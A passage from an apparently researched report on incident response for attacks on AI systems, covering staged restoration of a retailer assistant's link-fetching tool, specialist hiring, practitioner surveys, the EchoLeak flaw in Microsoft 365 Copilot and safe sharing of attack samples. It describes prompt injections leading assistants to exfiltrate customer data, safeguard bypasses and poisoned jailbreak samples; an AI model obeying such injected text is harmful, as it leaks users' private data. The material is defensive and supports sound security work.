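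| Stage | Who gets the function | Minimum length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nobody; the software records each link request without sending it | 3 days | Fewer than 6 of 6,000 honest emails wrongly blocked |
| Staff | Test accounts run by employees | 1 day | Every saved attack sample fails, and ordinary tasks work |
| Small share | 5% of incoming emails, chosen at random | 2 days | No request to an unapproved address |
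| Half | 50% of incoming emails | 2 days | The same, and no rise in complaints |
| Full | Everyone | 30 days of extra logging | Managers agree to end the extra monitoring |

A stage that passes without incident is weak evidence that the repair stops attacks. At 5 per cent of traffic, link fetching would be available for about 200 emails in two days. If one email in 5,000 is an attack, there is only a 4 per cent chance that those 200 would include one. The early stages are useful for finding broken features and wrongly blocked customers, and they limit the damage if the repair fails. To test the defence, staff should send disarmed copies of the saved attacks through the live system at each stage. The copies should contain invented customer details and an address on the retailer's own server.

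The plan also needs a condition for turning link fetching off again. If the assistant requests an unapproved address, the engineer on duty should disable link fetching without first proving that an attack caused the request. It helps to set this condition in advance, because staff who have just spent a week on a repair may be slow to admit that it has failed.

The company with the malware classifier can restore automatic delivery in a similar way. It has been holding outside programs until someone checks them. Once the retrained classifier passes its tests, the company could automatically release programs from long-standing suppliers first, then widen the group while people continue to check a random sample of the rest.

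The retailer should then add all the saved samples to its routine tests for every later change, including edits to the system prompt, new tools and new model versions. Sangfor's system checks each new version of its filter against all earlier threats, because training on one can weaken the defence against another. The retailer should also repeat the tests on a schedule to catch changes made by the provider.

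## Why are machine-learning security specialists needed, and how are they brought in?

The retailer's staff can replay saved emails, count wrongly blocked messages and restore link fetching in stages. They would find it harder to attack their own repair as a skilled opponent would, and a weak test could lead them to restore the function too early. A machine-learning security specialist knows how models learn and how attackers exploit what the models have learned. Many companies don't employ one, so they need to work out which parts of an incident call for a specialist and where to find one.

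### Tasks that need a specialist

When a model fails, responders need to know whether someone caused it on purpose. Security staff often don't know what a model's normal errors look like, and machine-learning engineers seldom have to consider that errors may be deliberate. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), one practitioner described a model that performed worse than its previous version. A badly configured filter had let one very common family of malware distort the model, but the result looked rather like a poisoning attack.

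A specialist can test whether a malicious file got past the classifier by chance. Suppose the company with the malware classifier obtains the original password-stealing program and makes 1,000 working copies, each with random changes about as large as the attacker's. If the classifier scores only 2 of them as clean, the altered file probably didn't get through by chance. But if the company receives 20 malicious files a day and they vary in the same random way, one will get through by chance about every 25 days. The specialist therefore also looks for signs that the changes were deliberate, such as padding that the program never uses.

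Responders may also need to know whether an attack works on other models. The retailer needs to know this before it switches to a fallback model, and a provider needs to know it to decide which customers to warn. Replaying the attacker's email on the fallback is a start, but 30 failures in 30 runs only show that this email probably works less than 10 per cent of the time, and an attacker would adjust the wording. If a specialist rewords the email for an hour and it then works 6 times in 30, the fallback offers little protection. Specialists also know which similarities between models matter, such as shared training data.

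Testing a repair adaptively, as described in the previous section, needs similar experience. *AI Security Literacy* (2026), which proposes a framework for teaching AI security in schools, notes that only the expert literature separates a defence that resists an adaptive attacker from one that "merely obscures gradients". A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change the model's output, and many automated attacks use it to choose their changes. Hiding the gradient makes those attacks fail, but the model may be just as easy to fool in another way. A generalist who ran a standard attack tool would see only failed attacks and might approve the repair.

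### What ordinary responders do better

The person who understands the model best is often a poor choice to lead the incident response. An engineer who spots a weak instruction in the system prompt may rewrite it before anyone has copied the old version. An experienced incident commander keeps a record of decisions, gives people deadlines and acts on incomplete information. Ordinary responders also have more practice at preserving evidence so that it can be relied on in a dispute.

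Ordinary responders are also better than machine-learning specialists at containing stolen accounts. In the MathGPT case described earlier, an attacker's prompt exposed an access key. They know how to cancel a key, find out where someone has used it and look for new accounts the thief may have created. A specialist who focused on the prompt could fail to cancel the key.

Some specialists may also focus too narrowly on the model. The practitioners interviewed by Grosse, Backes and colleagues (2021) for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* thought about the security of a whole workflow with many parts, while most academic research looked at individual models. This wider view helps in an incident because responders can often stop an attack fastest in the surrounding software.

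### What surveys show about skills

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each, the Microsoft researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person held both roles. Only 5 organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. Only 6, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

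Many security analysts in those interviews assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure against such attacks. Some organisations expected their providers to handle them. The sample included no startups and leaned towards fields such as finance and cybersecurity, so other companies may have been even less prepared. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before most companies had used a language model.

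Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 34.5 per cent reported knowledge of security and 28.7 per cent of attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3 per cent reported all three. These figures may be too high, because the researchers recruited partly through online groups, including one for a tool that tests models against attacks.

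Twenty-four participants (17.3 per cent) said that they had seen someone get round an AI system. When Grosse and colleagues asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five described evasion, but two of those cases involved errors by self-driving cars that the participants doubted anyone had caused deliberately. Similarly, practitioners in the 2021 interviews often confused machine-learning security with unrelated threats.

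*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worried little about attacks because outsiders had little access to their models, which may have been a good reason for the lack of skills. That reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant that reads email from anyone. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 78 per cent of organisations reported confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks, and attacks on AI models were among the most common kinds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. The figure includes suspected attacks, which are hard to confirm without machine-learning security skills.

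Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models. A machine-learning background had no significant effect. But the survey covered only 12 people, recruited around 2023, and one of the two results for a machine-learning background narrowly missed the usual significance cut-off of 0.05 (p = 0.056). The survey also measured concern, which doesn't necessarily reflect ability.

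The largest recent survey covers readiness more than specialist skills. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 professionals and found that 56 per cent didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32 per cent thought it could do so within 60 minutes, the time in which Microsoft wants teams to be able to take at least one containment action. Only 43 per cent had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

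In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39 per cent of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. A separate ISACA article reports that only 12 per cent had such a process and tested it regularly. These answers probably exaggerate the problem, because an auditor may not know what the engineers can do. ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, which gives it a reason to draw attention to the gap.

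None of these studies followed real incidents to see whether teams with specialists contained attacks sooner or made repairs that lasted. They are good evidence that the skills were scarce, but they can't show how much harm the shortage caused.

### Can general responders manage with a good playbook?

A company might do better to train the responders it already has. Microsoft says most fundamentals of incident response still apply to AI. *AI incident response plans*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an ordinary six-stage response plan is a useful framework if the company revises it to cover the new threats. It recommends asking whether anyone has practised the plan and who can decide to stop the system.

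The ISACA results support this view. To turn off link fetching, the retailer needs a working switch, an engineer who knows where it is and a rule that lets the engineer use it, none of which requires a specialist. A company that doesn't know how to halt its assistant would gain more from an afternoon's drill than from an expert in adversarial inputs. Microsoft also warns that teams with immature incident processes may not manage the coordination that staged repairs require, a problem that hiring a specialist wouldn't solve.

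The playbooks are the weak point in this argument. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, incidents involving adversarial inputs fall largely outside existing frameworks, and responders lack clear ways to detect them, identify who is behind them and repair the damage. It calls for playbooks tested in practice, with separate versions for providers, deployers and regulators. For example, a generalist who followed CoSAI's sample playbook for a malicious document might leave link fetching on.

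General responders can probably handle the first hours of most incidents. They may not need any help if the attack copies a known one and a change of permissions stops it. Specialists are most needed when nobody can explain why the attack worked, when the repair relies on a retrained model or classifier, or when another failure would cause harm that the company can't undo. The response plan should list these conditions, so that a tired commander doesn't have to decide during an incident whether a specialist is worth the fee.

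### How much of the analysis can AI do?

AI already does part of this work, but not reliably. Journal of Accountancy reports that in the 2026 SANS survey, 78 per cent of IT and security professionals actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Sixty-three per cent reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects and responds to threats, up from 45 per cent, and two-thirds said its guidance had misled them at least once. The rise in reported shortcomings doesn't mean that the tools got worse, because wider use gives people more chances to see failures. The survey covers security work in general, not just attacks on models.

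*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes earlier research in which experts usually preferred AI-assisted incident summaries, although more than half of the summaries needed factual corrections. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but one wrong document number in a well-written summary could still lead the retailer to quarantine a harmless record and leave the malicious one in its search.

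AI is most useful when staff can test its answers. If it identifies a document as the source of an injection, they can remove the document and replay the prompt. They can also run 1,000 AI-written variants of an attack to see which ones work. Sangfor updates its filter in a similar way, although a person still confirms every new threat.

A failed search for an attack is harder to interpret. In the tests of published defences described earlier, people found attacks that an automated search had missed, so a company that relied on the search alone would have overestimated its defences. Companies also have no quick way to check an AI system's opinion on whether an attacker caused a failure. For now, AI seems likely to let one specialist handle more incidents, but a company would be unwise to let AI alone decide when to turn link fetching back on.

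### CoSAI's matrix of roles

CoSAI recommends a response team with machine-learning engineers, data scientists, security analysts who know about AI, lawyers, business managers and communications staff. Its example matrix assigns five activities to four roles. A "responsible" person does the work, an "accountable" person has the final authority and answers for the result, a "consulted" person gives advice, and an "informed" person only needs to know.

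| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
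| Write the report afterwards | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The incident commander is therefore accountable for taking a model offline, the AI engineer does it, and the lawyers advise. Waiting for that advice could delay the response if no lawyer answers the phone at 2 a.m., so the retailer should get legal advice before an incident on measures such as disabling link fetching.

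In the matrix, the AI engineer both carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it. An engineer who built the assistant would therefore be investigating his own work. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the matrix, so the retailer could make a security analyst accountable instead. The retailer should also add a column for an outside specialist. A specialist on contract might be responsible for part of the investigation and consulted on restoring a function, but shouldn't have the authority to take the model offline, because the retailer bears the consequences.

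### Three ways to get a specialist

A provider, or a company whose main product is a detector, has good reason to employ its own specialists, who know the system, can attack it before release and can train other staff between incidents. Having one on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take at least five people working 40 hours each. Most companies would have to accept that their only specialist will sometimes be unavailable.

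A company with occasional incidents can hire a specialist on contract. To use invented prices, suppose an employee costs $250,000 a year, while a contractor charges $30,000 a year to be available and $400 for each hour of work. The contractor is cheaper if the company needs fewer than 550 hours of work a year. Two incidents of 60 hours each would bring the contractor's cost for the year to $78,000.

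The contractor will be slower at first because he doesn't know the system. The company can reduce the delay by having him visit before an incident, try out the test copy of the assistant and check that the logs contain what he would need. The contract should set a response time, cover confidentiality and list the systems he may attack. If the company rents its model, it should check the provider's terms, because a test that sends hundreds of attacks could get the company's account suspended.

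The retailer can afford to wait for a contractor if it turns off link fetching. Doing so costs $2,000 an hour in lost service, or $8,000 for a four-hour wait. If the retailer left the function on, a confirmed attack could cost $144,000 over the same four hours.

A small deployer may have nobody to call except its provider. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, the security of the computers that run it and standard safeguards. Deployers remain responsible for their prompts and the material they add to those prompts, for filtering in their own application and for detecting incidents. The retailer's provider could improve the model's resistance to injections, but it doesn't run the link-fetching tool and may never learn that the assistant leaked anything.

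A deployer without its own specialists should find out before an incident how to reach the provider's security team, since an ordinary support queue may take days. It should also choose a simpler product, because an assistant that can't fetch links or open other customers' records leaves much less to investigate.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, shows how the work can be divided when a deployer buys a finished product. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, without any work by the businesses that used Copilot.

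Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. They needed to understand both the model and the ordinary web software around it. Few businesses could spend that long studying a product they license from another company.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim demonstrates the attack and reports it privately to Microsoft |
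| April | Microsoft has a first fix |
| May | Further problems appear, and Microsoft deploys a fix on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory and Aim publishes its research |

Accounts differ on when Microsoft released the first fix. The Decoder reports that it came out in April, while TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* says the fix was ready by April but Microsoft delayed it after finding more flaws in May. The case study *EchoLeak* dates the server-side fix to May. Both news reports say the whole repair took about five months, which Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind.

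According to TechSpot, Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through each affected application. That failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and the attack had so many possible routes. Even a company with many specialists may therefore take months to fix the flaws behind an attack that combines a model with several other products.

SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw as critical but told customers they didn't need to do anything. Because the software ran on Microsoft's servers, no business could miss the update. But customers didn't know about the flaw until June, so they couldn't decide, for example, to stop Copilot from reading email from outside the company. Aim kept the details private to avoid helping attackers, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack. If someone else had found the flaw in February, the businesses most at risk would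 have had no warning.

The retailer built its own assistant around a rented model, so it can't expect the same service. The model's provider would repair it, but the retailer would have to repair the link-fetching tool, the case lookup and the retrieval store.

### What to send in the first hour

A specialist who receives a folder of unsorted logs will spend the first hour reading them. A short message with one good sample is more useful. For the attack on its assistant, the retailer could send:

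- A summary of what happened, with times, that separates facts from guesses. For example, the assistant sent one customer's address to an unknown server at 02:14, and staff suspect an email that arrived shortly before.
- A list of everything staff have disabled or changed since then, because a replay may give a different result after a change.
- A description of the system, including the model version, the tools it can use, the documents it searches and the actions that a person must approve.
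- One complete attack sample, as described in the section on preservation, in an encrypted archive. The password should go by phone.
- A warning about any evidence that will soon disappear, such as prompts that the provider deletes after a few days.
- The decision the retailer has to make and the deadline. "Can the assistant safely answer customers tonight with link fetching off?" is easier to answer than a request to look into the incident.

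Staff should describe the attack in their own words rather than paste the attacker's text into the message, because the specialist may also use an AI assistant to read email. They should leave out other customers' records unless the specialist asks for them. The message should name one person who can answer questions and another who can approve the specialist's recommendations.

If the sample isn't ready, the retailer should send the rest anyway. In a five-minute call, a specialist can warn staff not to restart a server, and that advice may be more useful than a careful analysis the next day.

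### Outside bodies that can help

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs two teams that are good places to report an attack that may work against many products. The CERT Coordination Center coordinates the disclosure of flaws that may affect several companies, and it published the warning about Cylance's malware detector. The AI Security Incident Response Team, which the institute set up in 2023, deals with flaws and incidents in AI systems. A company with an ongoing leak still needs its own responders.

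In 2020, Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps for ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE ATLAS now serves that purpose, and in 2024 MITRE added a scheme for sharing anonymised accounts of AI incidents between organisations. A responder can use ATLAS to look up a technique and see how others have dealt with it, though it helps less with an attack that nobody has reported before.

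The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook in January 2025 to guide companies that voluntarily share information about AI incidents with the government and one another. Raunak and Cihon take their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from the playbook. The definition covers events that actually or imminently endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of information stored on any of them. The retailer therefore wouldn't need proof of a leak before sharing what it knows.

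Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, are more useful before an attack than during one, because nobody can predict when a researcher will find something. The rules should state whether prompt injections qualify and how to send a sample safely, and should require researchers to use test accounts instead of real customers' data. Receiving few reports is weak evidence that a system is safe. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme later found a complete bypass of one version of its safeguards that its paid testers had missed.

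The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to include AI in incident-response standards and for response teams' technical equipment to take account of AI. This equipment includes "fly-away kits", portable sets of tools that a team can take to the site of an incident. The work was still at an early stage at the May 2026 workshop, where Raunak and Cihon presented NIST's two lines of work as plans and asked participants what other guidance they needed.

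The plan also called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security, to pass threat information between critical industries. The centre's status is less clear. Raunak and Cihon did not list it among the existing resources for their workshop, although that list was mainly documents. A company should check that the centre is operating and open to it before including it in a response plan.

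### Sharing samples without spreading the attack

Another company that receives the retailer's attack sample can search its logs for the same text, test its assistant and train its input classifier. Rapid Response, the method described in the previous section, can start from a single captured jailbreak, so even one shared sample could protect many companies. But attackers can also use any sample that is complete enough for defenders to replay.

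The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the sample, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with 10 recipients and 63 per cent with 200. The retailer can reduce the risk by varying how much detail each recipient gets.

| Recipient | What the retailer could send | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The full sample, with customers' details replaced | Improve the model or its filters, and look for the same attack on other customers |
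| A trusted group of defenders | The technique, the attacker's server address and, if needed for testing, the hidden text | Search their logs and test their own systems |
| The public | A description of the weakness and how to reduce the risk | Change their settings or stop using a function |

CoSAI advises companies to remove personal data, link the report to known techniques and tell the provider about flaws in its AI system. It also recommends a standard format, STIX, so that other companies' software can read the report. The sender can mark the report using the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. CoSAI acknowledges that many companies still share little, often because privacy law requires them to anonymise the data first and they don't want the extra work.

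Recipients should test a sample before using it. Researchers showed with Rapid Response that an attacker can prepare a jailbreak that damages a classifier trained on it, and a sharing group would let the attacker send it to many companies at once.

How soon to publish depends on who can act on the information. Copilot's customers couldn't repair EchoLeak themselves, so publishing a working sample in February would have helped attackers more than customers. A general warning might still have let cautious businesses restrict what Copilot could read. When deployers have to make the repair themselves, they need the technical details early, even though some may reach attackers. Publishing after a repair is safer but still carries some risk, because some users install updates late and others may have a version that never received the repair, as happened with the home edition of Cylance's detector.
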